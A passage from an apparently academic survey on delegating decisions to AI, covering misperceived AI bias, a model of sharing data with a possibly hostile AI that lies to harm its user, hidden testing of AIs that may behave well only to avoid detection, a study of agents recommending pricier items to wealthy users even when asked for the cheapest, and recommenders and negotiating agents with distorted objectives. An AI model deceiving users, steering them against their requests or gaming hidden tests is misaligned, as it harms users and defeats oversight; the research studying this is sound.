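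The experiment measured beliefs but didn't let anyone delegate a decision. He and colleagues use a model to work out the effects such beliefs would have. In their model, a user can decide without studying the problem, with an average loss that we scale to 1. She can study it, losing c, and then decide perfectly. Or she can delegate for free to an AI that misses the right action by b, with a true loss of b².

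Suppose b is 1.5, so her loss from delegating is really 2.25 and she should never delegate. If she perceives only a fifth of the bias, about the highest share in the experiment, she thinks the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. She then delegates whenever studying the problem would lower her payoff by more than 0.09, and ends up worse off than without the AI.

Better alignment can even hurt such a user. Suppose she perceives only half of the AI's bias. If b is 2.1, she expects to lose about 1.10 by delegating, so she never delegates and never loses more than 1. If a better-aligned version reduces b to 1.9, she expects to lose only about 0.90. She now delegates whenever she would lose more than that by studying the problem, and each time she actually loses 3.61.

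When users project their own tastes onto an AI, a user with more unusual tastes can also do better, because she doesn't expect the AI to suit her. Suppose the AI always chooses what is right for the average person, and a user's ideal action differs from that by θ. She loses θ² if she delegates and at most 1 if she decides for herself. If she believes that the AI goes 40% of the way towards her own taste, she expects to lose only (0.6θ)² by delegating. With θ at 1.6, this expected loss is about 0.92, so she sometimes delegates and loses 2.56. With θ at 1.7, it is more than 1, so she never delegates and never loses more than 1.

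These losses come from both the model's assumptions and the data, and we don't know how often people make such mistakes when they can delegate real decisions. GPT-4o also had to answer without first working through the problem, and it knew nothing about the user. Newer models may behave more as people expect. He and colleagues think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto the AI is more likely to persist, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same AI, and they can't all be right.

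## Deciding how much to tell an AI whose goals are unknown

The comparisons between delegating and acting alone assumed that the user knew the AI's bias or could estimate it. Often she can do neither, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that any practical framework for delegation has to account for this uncertainty. But she can still control what the AI knows about her problem. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, work out how much she should tell it.

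Their main example is a hospital deciding which patients to treat, but the model also fits the repair example. Suppose the user owns many machines, and 30% of them are faulty. She gains 1 by repairing a faulty machine, loses 1 by repairing a sound one, and gets 0 from leaving a machine alone. (These payoffs measure her gain over repairing nothing. Adding 0.7 gives the payoffs used in the earlier repair examples.) The game has four steps:

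1. The user chooses which extra data about each machine the AI may use, for example which supplier made it. She knows how many machines each supplier made, but not how suppliers relate to faults.
2. Nature, the economists' name for whatever settles the facts that no player controls, determines that relationship.
3. The AI, which knows the relationship, reports a fault rate for each supplier.
4. The user repairs the machines whose reported fault rate is at least one half.

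The AI is either aligned or hostile. An aligned AI reports the truth, and a hostile one reports whatever makes the user's payoff as low as possible. Even a hostile AI has to report fault rates that average 30%, because the user could detect any other average from her own records.

Fudenberg and Liang judge each choice of data by its best-case and worst-case payoffs. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the data separate faulty machines from sound ones as well as they could. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and the data relate to faults in whatever way lets the AI do the most damage.

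### More data, more help and more harm

Suppose she tells the AI only which machines came from a small supplier that made 10% of them. In the best case, all of these are faulty, the AI reports this, and she gains 0.1. In the worst case, they are all sound, the AI calls them all faulty, and she loses 0.1. The AI can't persuade her to repair the other 90%, because she would have to believe that at least half of those were faulty. That would be 45% of all her machines, and she knows that only 30% are faulty.

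| Data she gives the AI | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A label that singles out 10% of machines | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A label that singles out 30% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| A label that splits them in half | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| A detailed log of every machine | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The last two rows are poor choices. With the half-and-half label, she repairs many sound machines even in the best case. With the detailed log, a hostile AI can pick out 60% of the machines, all of them sound, and claim that half are faulty. This is consistent with the overall rate, so she repairs them all. (The AI that committed to a reporting rule got her to make just as many repairs, but half of those were justified.)

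The efficient frontier is the set of worst-case and best-case payoff pairs where she can't improve one payoff without lowering the other. When fewer than a third of machines are faulty, every pair on the frontier has a worst case of −q and a best case of q, where q is the share of machines that the label singles out. On the frontier, q ranges from 0 to the share of machines that are faulty. Raising the best case therefore lowers the worst case by the same amount.

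The best data single out a rare group of machines and don't distinguish among the rest. The rare group can consist of several smaller ones. If the user will accept needless repairs on at most 10% of her machines, she should choose data that single out 10% of them in total.

A user who cares about her average payoff has a simpler choice. If she assigns probability α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best case, she expects to gain q(1 − 2α). She should single out the full 30% if α is below one half and share nothing if it is above. At α = 0.1, her expected gain is 0.24, which is more than she gets alone but less than the 0.3 she could hope for from an AI she knew to be aligned.

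The user can lose in the worst case because she acts on the report without knowing whether an honest or a hostile AI wrote it. This is consistent with the proof that free advice can't hurt on average, since a user with the right α who chooses her data accordingly never expects to lose.

### When the AI has more room to lie

A hostile AI can do more damage when faults are more common. Suppose 40% of machines are faulty and a label marks exactly the faulty ones. The AI can report that none of the labelled machines are faulty and that two thirds of the others are. This is consistent with the overall rate, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The user then repairs the unlabelled 60%, all of which are sound, and loses 0.6.

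She can prevent this with a label that singles out slightly less than 20% of machines. The AI then can't claim that half of the other machines are faulty, because that half would make up more than 40% of all machines. Fudenberg and Liang call this choice the hedge point. The last column of the table shows when each choice has the highest expected payoff.

| Choice | Machines singled out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if α is |
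|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Hedge | just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | none | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

If she has records for several groups, she makes this choice separately for each. In one of the paper's examples, 65% of patients in one group and 52% in another need a heart procedure. By the paper's formula, the hospital should start hedging in the first group when α passes 12.5%, but in the second only when α passes about 48%. Hedging in the second group would leave the AI with influence over only 4% of patients, so the hospital would give up almost all of the AI's help.

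Another safeguard is a quota. In the June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang let the user fix in advance what share of each group gets treated, while the AI chooses which members to treat. If 40% of machines are faulty and the quota is 40%, a hostile AI can waste repairs on at most 40% of the machines, so the user loses 0.4 instead of 0.6. A quota is practical because she can count repairs even when she can't tell which ones were justified.

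### Unhelpful data and hostile AIs

So far, α has combined two risks, because the worst case requires both a hostile AI and unfavourable data. An appendix to the 2025 paper separates them. The table shows her payoff when 30% of machines are faulty and the label singles out 30%.

| | Unfavourable data | Favourable data |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI | −0.3 | 0 |
| Aligned AI | 0 | 0.3 |

If the AI is aligned, the least favourable data reveal nothing, and the AI says so. If the AI is hostile but the label marks the faulty machines, any repair it could recommend would help the user, so it claims that the label means nothing, and she repairs nothing.

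Let α now be the probability that the AI is hostile, and β the separate probability that the data are unfavourable. Her expected gain is

0.3 × [(1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ] = 0.3 × (1 − α − β).

She should share the label only if α and β add up to less than 1. The more confident she is that the data are useful, the more risk of a hostile AI she can accept.

The user may also be able to choose data that can mislead in only one direction. For example, Fudenberg and Liang suggest that some patterns of irregular heartbeat might prove that a patient needs the procedure, while no pattern could prove that he doesn't. They show that when at most a third of cases need treatment, the user should never limit how strongly the data can point towards treatment but may want to limit how strongly they can point against it.

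In the machine example, suppose the best and worst cases are equally likely. With unrestricted data, her expected gain is zero. The best restricted data single out about 16% of machines and guarantee that at least 16% of any group the AI names are faulty. She then gains 0.16 in the best case and loses 0.11 in the worst, for an expected gain of about 0.03. Data of this kind are worth sharing until the probability of the worst case reaches about 71%.

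The model's result that a simple label is better than a detailed log relies heavily on the best case. A user has little reason to expect a label she knows nothing about to mark exactly the faulty machines, and a log is more likely to contain what an aligned AI needs. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that future work could link how informative the data are to how detailed they are. They also leave open the case of an AI that is only partly aligned.

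Besides limiting data, a user can respond to unknown goals by testing the AI. Fudenberg and Liang describe work by Chen and others in which a user gives the AI many tasks without revealing which are tests. If a misaligned AI can't remember its earlier tasks well, it either behaves well to avoid detection or eventually reveals that it is misaligned.

### Agents that guess what a user can afford

People who use personal agents already decide how much to reveal to them, often by connecting an email account. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with such access in *Et Tu, Brute?*. Each agent recommended five items from a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans in Colorado or doctoral programmes in computer science. The study covered 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families in about 325,000 runs.

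The 32 users were fictional, all named Alex. They covered every combination of wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Everyone faced the same prices, so an agent could change what a user paid only by recommending different items.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive items to wealthy users in every category with enough valid results. The table shows the gap for flights, which is the average price recommended to wealthy users minus the average for low-income users who made the same requests.

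| Model | Full profile | Finances hidden | Job hidden | All ten emails | Only two emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $59 | $248 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $91 | $175 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $23 | $68 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $41 | $149 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $5 | $13 |

For insurance, the gap with a full profile was $284 a month for Claude Opus 4.8 and $122 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs but hardly used them for flights, so an agent can have information about a user's wealth without acting on it.

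Priyanshu and colleagues tested a request for the cheapest option, which was the closest they came to telling the model to ignore the user's wealth. Given this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income ones, a gap of $208. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only $21 and $20. A firm price limit, such as "under $200", brought the gap close to zero for most of the more capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

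The limit works for much the same reason as Fudenberg and Liang's quota. The user can check that a flight costs less than $200 without knowing why the agent chose it. But the limit rules out a $210 flight that she might have preferred.

The study measured prices but not how well the recommendations suited users. Wealthy users got more direct flights and better cabins, which some real travellers would gladly pay for. The only clear failures were cases where a user asked for the cheapest option and got something else. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* reports that the paper has not been peer reviewed, and that OpenAI replied that the version tested differs from its shopping product.

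The results also differ from what Fudenberg and Liang's model predicts for a hostile AI. In the model, hiding data cannot make the worst case worse, because a hostile AI already does as much damage as the data allow. In the study, hiding the user's job often widened the gap, by 40% for GPT-5.5 and insurance. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents relied more on the remaining financial information. Their behavior looks more like a habit picked up in training than a plan to harm the user, and hiding some of the information behind a habit can strengthen the habit.

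### Withholding, disguising and comparing

A user who suspects that her agent is steering her according to her wealth can withhold information. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with private information recommended flights that were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for low-income users. A wealthy user therefore gains from withholding everything if the better flight she would otherwise be offered is worth less than $85 extra to her. A low-income user who withholds everything would see more expensive flights, so she gains only if they are worth over $51 more to her.

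For insurance, the private information added $172 a month for wealthy users and took off $14 for low-income ones, although the $14 could be due to chance. But a user who withholds everything also hides any chronic illness, which the agent needs to know about to find suitable cover. If she hides only her finances, she removes most of the gap and keeps the rest of the personalisation.

Withholding some information can backfire if the user hides the wrong things. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two of the ten emails, it opened the two about money first in 97% of runs, and its gap for flights was almost twice as large as when it could read the whole inbox. She would do better to hide those two emails than to limit how many the agent can read.

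An agent that knows nothing about a shopper has to guess what she likes. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, a journalist asked three Claude models to choose from the same 20 coffees, 50 times each, without describing the shopper. Two favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Claude Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times as the safest option. A shopper who wanted a light roast would have got a better result by saying so. Her taste in coffee reveals little about her income, so she can often tell the agent what it needs to know without giving it access to her email.

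She could also give false financial details. The study lets us estimate how much this would change the price, because its wealthy and low-income groups had the same mix of jobs, health, life events and neighbourhoods. With Claude Opus 4.8, a wealthy user who passed as poor could expect to see flights about $198 cheaper.

But she would also get what the agent considers suitable for a poor user. The disguise would lower her insurance premium by $284 a month, or about $3,400 a year. The cheaper plans tend to have higher deductibles and cover less, so if she is ill, her extra medical bills could easily exceed the saving. A false profile could also cause trouble if the agent uses it to fill in an application.

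A third response is to make the same request under two profiles, one wealthy and one poor, and compare the recommendations. If she can judge the flights herself, having both lists can't leave her worse off than having either one alone, apart from the extra time. She learns whether wealth affects the recommendations, but she still has to decide whether the more expensive flight is worth the extra money.

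*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) provides some theoretical support for comparing answers. In its model, varying a person's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately can show how far an AI's advice responds to the facts, even though nobody can change the facts. A shopper could similarly vary her stated income and her stated taste for comfort one at a time.

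One pair of answers is weak evidence, though, because an agent may recommend different items even when the profile hasn't changed. Priyanshu and colleagues ran 20 trials for each invented user under each kind of access. A user would also need to repeat the comparison many times to get a reliable answer, and that effort makes more sense for a year of health insurance than for a single flight.

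## A recommender that maximises engagement and a user who trains it

Recommender systems use a person's clicks and viewing time to choose what to show her. She can therefore influence a recommender without describing herself, by skipping a song she likes or pressing "like" on one she doesn't. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (October 2025), Ali Shirali studies when this is worth the effort. In the model, the user moves first by committing to a pattern of clicks, and the algorithm responds. Unlike the shortlisting AI with its fixed ranking, this algorithm changes what it offers as it learns from her choices.

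### An impulsive part and a reflective part

One of Shirali's examples is a music app that someone opens at work. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer, X, whose songs are engaging and distracting. Whatever she starts, the app keeps playing more of the same until she stops it. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| | Calm music | Singer X |
|---|---|---|
| Listening time once she starts | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
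| Value to her while she works | 1 | 0.9 |

Her reflective part (which psychologists call system 2) decides whether to play what the app offers. Once the music is on, her impulsive part (system 1) decides how long she listens. Here, she listens longer to what she values less. If her listening time matched the value she got, she could train the app just by listening.

The algorithm is designed to maximise listening time, not to harm the listener, but if she plays everything it offers, offering calm music would not increase that time. The same conflict can arise with chatbots. Shirali mentions a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming what they say, even if this delays their progress.

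The model groups users by what they want in a given session, so the same person can be a worker in the morning and a fan in the evening. The algorithm has past data on how each group behaves but isn't told which group the current user belongs to. In each of a session's many interactions, it offers something, records whether the user plays it, and updates its estimate of her group by Bayes' rule.

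### The critical horizon

Suppose the algorithm has identified her as a worker. If workers play singer X with probability f when it comes up, offering it yields 20f minutes on average, while offering calm music yields 10. The algorithm therefore does better by offering calm music only if f is below one half. Identifying what she values isn't enough to change its behaviour, because workers must also be willing to refuse singer X more than half the time.

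The algorithm's first offer depends on the sizes of the groups. If workers always refuse singer X and fans always refuse calm music, opening with singer X yields 20 minutes from every fan, and opening with calm music yields 10 minutes from every worker. When workers outnumber fans by more than two to one, the algorithm opens with calm music, and workers get what they want without refusing anything.

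When there are fewer workers, the algorithm opens with singer X. A worker who refuses it reveals her group, because no fan would refuse. She gets nothing from that interaction and calm music from then on. Let r be the value of the rewarding item, t the value of the tempting one, and H the number of interactions she takes into account. If she plays along, she gets Ht. If she refuses once, she gets (H − 1)r. Refusing is better if

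H > r/(r − t).

The right-hand side is the critical horizon, which is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in the music example. A user who looks more than 10 interactions ahead refuses singer X and steers the algorithm to calm music. If she looks less far ahead, she plays singer X every time, so the algorithm steers her.

Shirali's model has no last interaction, and each interaction counts for γ times as much to the user as the one before, where γ is less than 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which Shirali calls the user's effective horizon. If H stands for this sum, the totals and the condition are the same as above. Refusing only some of the time is never better than both extremes, because it gives up some of the music and takes longer to reveal the user's group.

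The critical horizon is long when the two items are close in value. If singer X were worth only 0.5 to her at work, a horizon of more than 2 would be enough. At 0.95, she would need a horizon of more than 20, but would lose only 0.05 each time she accepted X. Those losses can still add up over a long session. When the critical horizon is 10, someone who plays only five things in a session is right not to train the recommender, however patient she is.

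### Why an extra click helps

Suppose the app adds a small button for showing disinterest. Pressing it takes the user effort c and gives her no direct benefit. In equilibrium, a far-sighted worker who is offered singer X presses the button and plays the music just under half the time.

The button saves her most of the cost of refusing. Without it, refusal was the only way to reveal her group, so she gave up the whole value of the first interaction. The click now reveals her group, and she only has to refuse often enough for the algorithm to prefer calm music. Let k be the listening time for the rewarding item divided by that for the tempting one, here 10/20 = 0.5. She gets about kt − c from the first interaction instead of nothing, so the condition becomes

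H > (r − (kt − c))/(r − t).

If c is 0.05, she gets 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4 from the first interaction, and the critical horizon falls from 10 to 6.

| Value of the tempting item | Critical horizon without the button | Critical horizon with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 11.5 |

The button is worth using only if c is less than kt. It helps least when the temptation is strongest. If singer X kept her listening for 100 minutes instead of 20, she could play X less than a tenth of the time, and the critical horizon would fall only from 10 to 9.6.

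The click is informative because only workers have a reason to press the button. A fan who pressed it would incur the cost and then get calm music, which she doesn't want. The click would be informative even without a cost, and the formula gives the shortest horizon when c is zero. In practice, some cost might still help by discouraging careless presses. These don't occur in the model because of the assumption that nobody presses the button when offered her favourite.

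Clicking the button would also achieve nothing if workers still played singer X every time. The click would identify them as workers, but the algorithm would keep offering singer X because that produces more listening time.

### Do people steer their recommenders?

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence what they will see later. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online, then excluded those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results, which left 657. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. The songs were random, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

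Half the participants learned that the music player would use their behaviour to make recommendations for them at the end. The others learned only that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, a third of participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, a third learned that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest learned nothing new.

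Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes per session than those who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback, as a far-sighted user does in Shirali's model.

Participants' behaviour also depended on what they thought the algorithm tracked. Those who thought it tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time. The listening-time group rated fewer songs than participants given no new information, although its instructions didn't mention ratings. Cen and colleagues take this as a sign that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

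If participants were acting strategically, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it, but the experiment found no clear evidence of this. Perhaps people who expected no recommendations still followed habits from their own music apps. The promise of recommendations may also have made participants more interested in the task, which could explain some of the extra clicks.

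The promise had a larger effect on people who used music recommenders more than once a week, raising their number of ratings by 4.7, compared with 1.5 for less frequent users. This fits the critical horizon, because people who expect many more recommendations have more to gain from steering. Participants under 35 responded mostly by skipping more songs, while older participants mostly pressed more buttons.

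When asked about their own apps, about 47% of participants described behaving strategically, 28% didn't, and the rest gave unclear answers. These percentages are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it labelled strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions. Some participants withheld a "like" from a song they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts, and one tried to confuse the algorithm by leaving the room while something played.

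Other surveys find similar behaviour. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared to shape their own feeds and to resist the suppression of marginalised groups in other people's feeds. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), most had tried to influence their own recommendations, and 32 had deliberately interacted with content or avoided it to influence what others saw.

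None of these studies shows that steering makes people better off. In the music experiment, steering couldn't improve the songs people heard during the sessions, because those songs were random. Cen and colleagues leave the question of whether people benefit to future work. There is some evidence that a temporary change in behaviour can have lasting effects on a real feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign produced, and people's engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. But these people weren't trying to train the recommender, and more engagement doesn't mean they valued what they saw.

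### When steering misleads the platform

A platform can gain from users who steer it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, study a model in which the platform first fixes its algorithm and the user then responds, knowing exactly how it works. In their main example, a film site earns 1 from every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film she likes and loses 1 by clicking on one she doesn't. The site can represent only three kinds of user: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything.

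Suppose the site has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and she likes 80 of the horror films and 60 of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the site treats her as someone who will watch anything and shows her both kinds equally, so she likes 70% of what she sees. If she ignores all comedies, including the ones she would enjoy, the site shows her almost nothing but horror, and she likes about 80% of what she sees. Both she and the site are better off, because the site can't represent her real tastes and her clicks now point it to the closest tastes it can represent that suit her.

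Suppose the site considers changing its algorithm so that it almost stops showing films it classes as toxic. These include 50 of the horror films she likes and 40 of the comedies she doesn't. She would like only 30 of the remaining 50 horror films, but all 60 remaining comedies. She would therefore start ignoring horror and clicking on comedies.

| Algorithm | What she clicks on | Share of recommendations she clicks on |
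|---|---|---|
| Current, if she doesn't steer | Everything she likes | 70% |
| Current, if she steers | Horror films she likes | about 80% |
| New, as the site predicts | Horror films | slightly less than now |
| New, as it turns out | Comedies she likes | almost 100% |

The site's prediction is wrong because its data show a user who never clicks on comedies, so it might abandon a change that would have helped both the site and the user. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such errors can be large even when the new algorithm is very close to the old one and the site can represent almost any kind of user. The data still predict clicks well under the current algorithm, so the site may not notice a problem until it changes the algorithm.

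A more detailed model of users can also leave the site worse off. If the site adds a fourth kind of user to its model, one who behaves like the steering user but is shown a worse feed, the steering user can no longer get the feed she wanted by acting as before. She may then switch to behaviour that gives the site fewer clicks.

Experiments on live platforms face a similar problem. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may get more likes because users are trying to steer it towards different content. A platform could respond by tracking behaviour that users don't yet manipulate, such as how fast they scroll, but users may change that too once they find out.

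### When better controls are worth offering

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry propose making steering unnecessary instead. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no reason to behave strategically and guarantees them at least a certain average payoff. They suggest platforms could let users choose between several algorithms or offer them better ways to give feedback. The platform would then learn more about what users like from their ordinary behaviour.

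Whether this benefits the platform depends on its source of revenue. Suppose that in Shirali's example a session has 100 interactions, the algorithm first recommends singer X, and pressing the disinterest button lowers the user's utility by 0.05. An aligned recommender would give her a utility of 100.

| User's effective horizon | Her payoff without the button | Her payoff with it | Listening time without it | Listening time with it |
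|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 90 | 90 | 2,000 minutes | 2,000 minutes |
| Between 6 and 10 | 90 | 99.4 | 2,000 minutes | about 1,000 minutes |
| Above 10 | 99 | 99.4 | 990 minutes | about 1,000 minutes |

With the button, the platform gains about 10 minutes of listening from each far-sighted user and loses about 1,000 from each user in the middle group. A platform that cares only about listening time should therefore offer the button only if it has at least 100 far-sighted users for every user in the middle group. A platform that earns its money from subscriptions might decide differently, because people are more likely to keep paying for a service they value. The button also gives the platform better data, which is another reason to offer it, especially if the platform often changes its algorithm.

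### Who pays for the steering

In Shirali's model, a user can't find suitable music without the algorithm, so her payoff from acting alone is 0. Even the user who hears only singer X does better than that. She is protected because she can refuse, on reflection, anything that isn't worth starting. If she also acted on impulse when choosing what to start, she could end up worse off than without the app.

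No user does better with this recommender than with an aligned one. The far-sighted user comes close, losing 1 per session without the button and 0.6 with it. Her loss doesn't grow with the length of the session, but the short-sighted user loses another 0.1 with every interaction. The button is most useful to the middle group and doesn't help the users with the least foresight, who arguably need help most.

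The film example makes steering look easier than this. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry include a penalty for departing from one's natural behaviour, but they count only the user's payoff in the long run. By then, she sees almost no comedies, so she rarely has to hold back from clicking on one. They leave out the penalties she incurs before that point, which are the whole burden in Shirali's model.

Shirali assumes that all users have the same foresight, but notes that the analysis extends to users who differ. In a mixed group, users who don't plan ahead can make it harder for those who do to steer the algorithm. Suppose 75 of every 100 listeners are workers, the other 25 are fans who refuse calm music, and the algorithm looks only one recommendation ahead. If every worker would refuse singer X, opening with singer X earns 25 × 20 = 500 minutes, while calm music earns 75 × 10 = 750 minutes. The algorithm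 therefore opens with calm music, and no worker has to refuse anything.

Now suppose 25 of the workers play whatever comes on. Opening with singer X earns 50 × 20 = 1,000 minutes, while calm music still earns 750, so the algorithm opens with singer X. Over a session of 100 interactions, each of these 25 workers gets 90 instead of 100. Each of the other 50 workers gets 99, because she now has to refuse singer X at the start of every session.

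The model also treats each group as a single player whose members all follow the same rule. One real listener can't change what the algorithm has learned about thousands of people like her. If most of them listen whenever singer X comes on, the algorithm may treat her refusal as a passing mood instead of a sign of what she wants.

People with unusual tastes may have to work hardest to train a recommender. In a model by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, a new user first chooses what to watch, knowing that the system will base its later recommendations on those choices. Users, especially those with minority tastes, exaggerate how much they differ from others so that the system can tell them apart. Someone who likes both mainstream films and a rare genre might at first have to avoid mainstream films she enjoys, because watching them would make her look like the majority.

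## An AI that bargains or competes on the user's behalf

An AI agent that negotiates a price or runs a business deals with people other than its user, and they adjust to what they expect it to do. The proof that free advice can't hurt a user assumed that nobody else reacts to her having the AI. When others do react, the strong claim can be true, and an AI can be worth using because of its misalignment. By contrast, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* describes an AI that is worth using despite its misalignment, because it has opportunities that a better-aligned AI lacks.

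The economist Thomas Schelling described the human version in 1960. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, quotes his remark that extortionists use thugs or sadists to collect their money. Once a victim has refused to pay, an extortionist may see no profit in hurting him. A thug who enjoys violence will hurt him anyway, so victims who know about the thug pay.

Vickers applies the idea to a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. Suppose the user owns the only bakery in town and an AI manages it. If a rival opens a second bakery, the AI can share the market or start a price war.

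| Rival | User's AI | User's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | Does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Opens | Shares the market | 4 | 3 |
| Opens | Starts a price war | 1 | −2 |

If the rival opens his bakery, an AI with the same objective as the user would split the market with him, because the user earns 4 that way and only 1 in a price war. The rival knows this, so he opens, and she earns 4. An AI that cares mainly about market share would start a price war if he opened. If the rival knows that, he stays out, and the user earns 10 without a price war.

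A stubborn agent can help in bargaining for the same reason. Suppose the user has a machine that is worth 4 to her and 10 to a buyer, who makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If her AI accepts anything above 4, he offers slightly more than 4 and she gains almost nothing. If it refuses anything below 9, he offers 9 and she gains 5. But the buyer may have an AI too. If his AI refuses to pay more than 5, there is no sale, and they miss out on a combined gain of 6.

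### Two firms that choose how much to produce

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out how far a firm's owner should distort her manager's objective. In a simple version of their model, two firms make the same product. The user's firm produces q₁, the rival's produces q₂, and Q is the total. Each unit sells for 1 − Q more than it costs, so the user earns q₁(1 − Q). Each owner lets an agent choose their firm's quantity, and each agent knows the other's objective.

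A faithful agent maximises its owner's profit, so the user's agent responds to q₂ by producing (1 − q₂)/2, and the rival's agent responds to q₁ in the same way. In equilibrium, both produce 1/3, the margin on each unit is 1/3, and each owner earns 1/9.

Now suppose the user's agent likes output for its own sake and values each unit at s more than the profit it brings. Its best response becomes (1 + s − q₂)/2. If the rival's agent is still faithful, solving the two equations gives

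q₁ = (1 + 2s)/3 and q₂ = (1 − s)/3.

The rival's agent produces less because it expects the user's agent to flood the market. The margin on each unit is now (1 − s)/3, so the user earns

(1 + 2s)(1 − s)/9.

Her profit is highest when s is 1/4. Her agent then produces 1/2, the rival's produces 1/4, and the margin falls to 1/4. She earns 1/8, which is more than the 1/9 she earned with a faithful agent, and the rival earns 1/16. This is the same outcome she would get as the leader in a Stackelberg game, although both agents choose their quantities at the same time.

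The rival can choose an output-loving agent too. If the two agents value extra output at s₁ and s₂, the user earns

(1 + 2s₁ − s₂)(1 − s₁ − s₂)/9,

and her best choice of s₁ is (1 − s₂)/4. The rival's best choice has the same form, so in equilibrium both choose 1/5.

| Agents | User's output | Rival's output | Margin | User's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both faithful | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
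| Only the user's loves output | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Both love output | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Each owner now earns 2/25, less than the 1/9 each earned when both agents were faithful. An owner who switched back to a faithful agent while the other did not would earn even less, about 0.071. If the user can work out the best quantity herself, she would also earn 1/9 with no agents in the market, so both owners are worse off than if neither had an agent. Customers gain because they get more of the product at a lower price.

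Together, the owners would earn the most if both agents disliked output. If both agents valued each unit at 1/4 less than its profit, each would produce 1/4 and each owner would earn 1/8. But either owner would then gain by switching, secretly or openly, to an agent that liked output.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners create this taste for output by paying managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If each unit costs 1 to make, the equilibrium weights are 80% on profit and 20% on revenue. The distortion shrinks toward zero as the number of firms grows. In the example, the agents' extra value for a unit falls from 0.2 with two firms to about 0.09 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred. A monopolist wants a faithful agent because she has no rival to influence.

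### Why not just give the agent an order?

The user could get the same 1/8 by publicly ordering a faithful agent to produce 1/2. Fershtman and Judd point out that if owners know the demand in advance, such orders work as well as distorted objectives. The orders also create a second equilibrium, in which both owners order 1/3 and each earns 1/9. An agent under a fixed order doesn't react to the other agent, so neither owner can gain from a distortion.

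Fixed orders work less well if demand is uncertain. Suppose the margin is 0.8 − Q or 1.2 − Q with equal chance, and only the agents find out which before they choose. With a faithful rival, the user's expected profit depends on her agent as follows:

| User's agent | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.116 |
| Ordered to produce 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Values each unit at 1/4 more than its profit | 0.129 |
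| Faithful, but publicly bound to produce 0.4 or 0.6 depending on demand | 0.130 |

The output-loving agent does better than the fixed order because it adjusts to demand. But the faithful agent in the last row does best, so the strong claim is true only if the aligned AI can't commit itself in advance. A misaligned AI lets the user make threats or promises that others wouldn't believe from an aligned one.

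### When firms compete on price

Distorted objectives can also benefit both owners. Suppose two shops sell similar products and choose their markups over cost. A shop with markup p₁ sells 1 − p₁ + p₂/2 units when the other's markup is p₂. With faithful agents, both markups are 0.67 and each owner earns 0.444.

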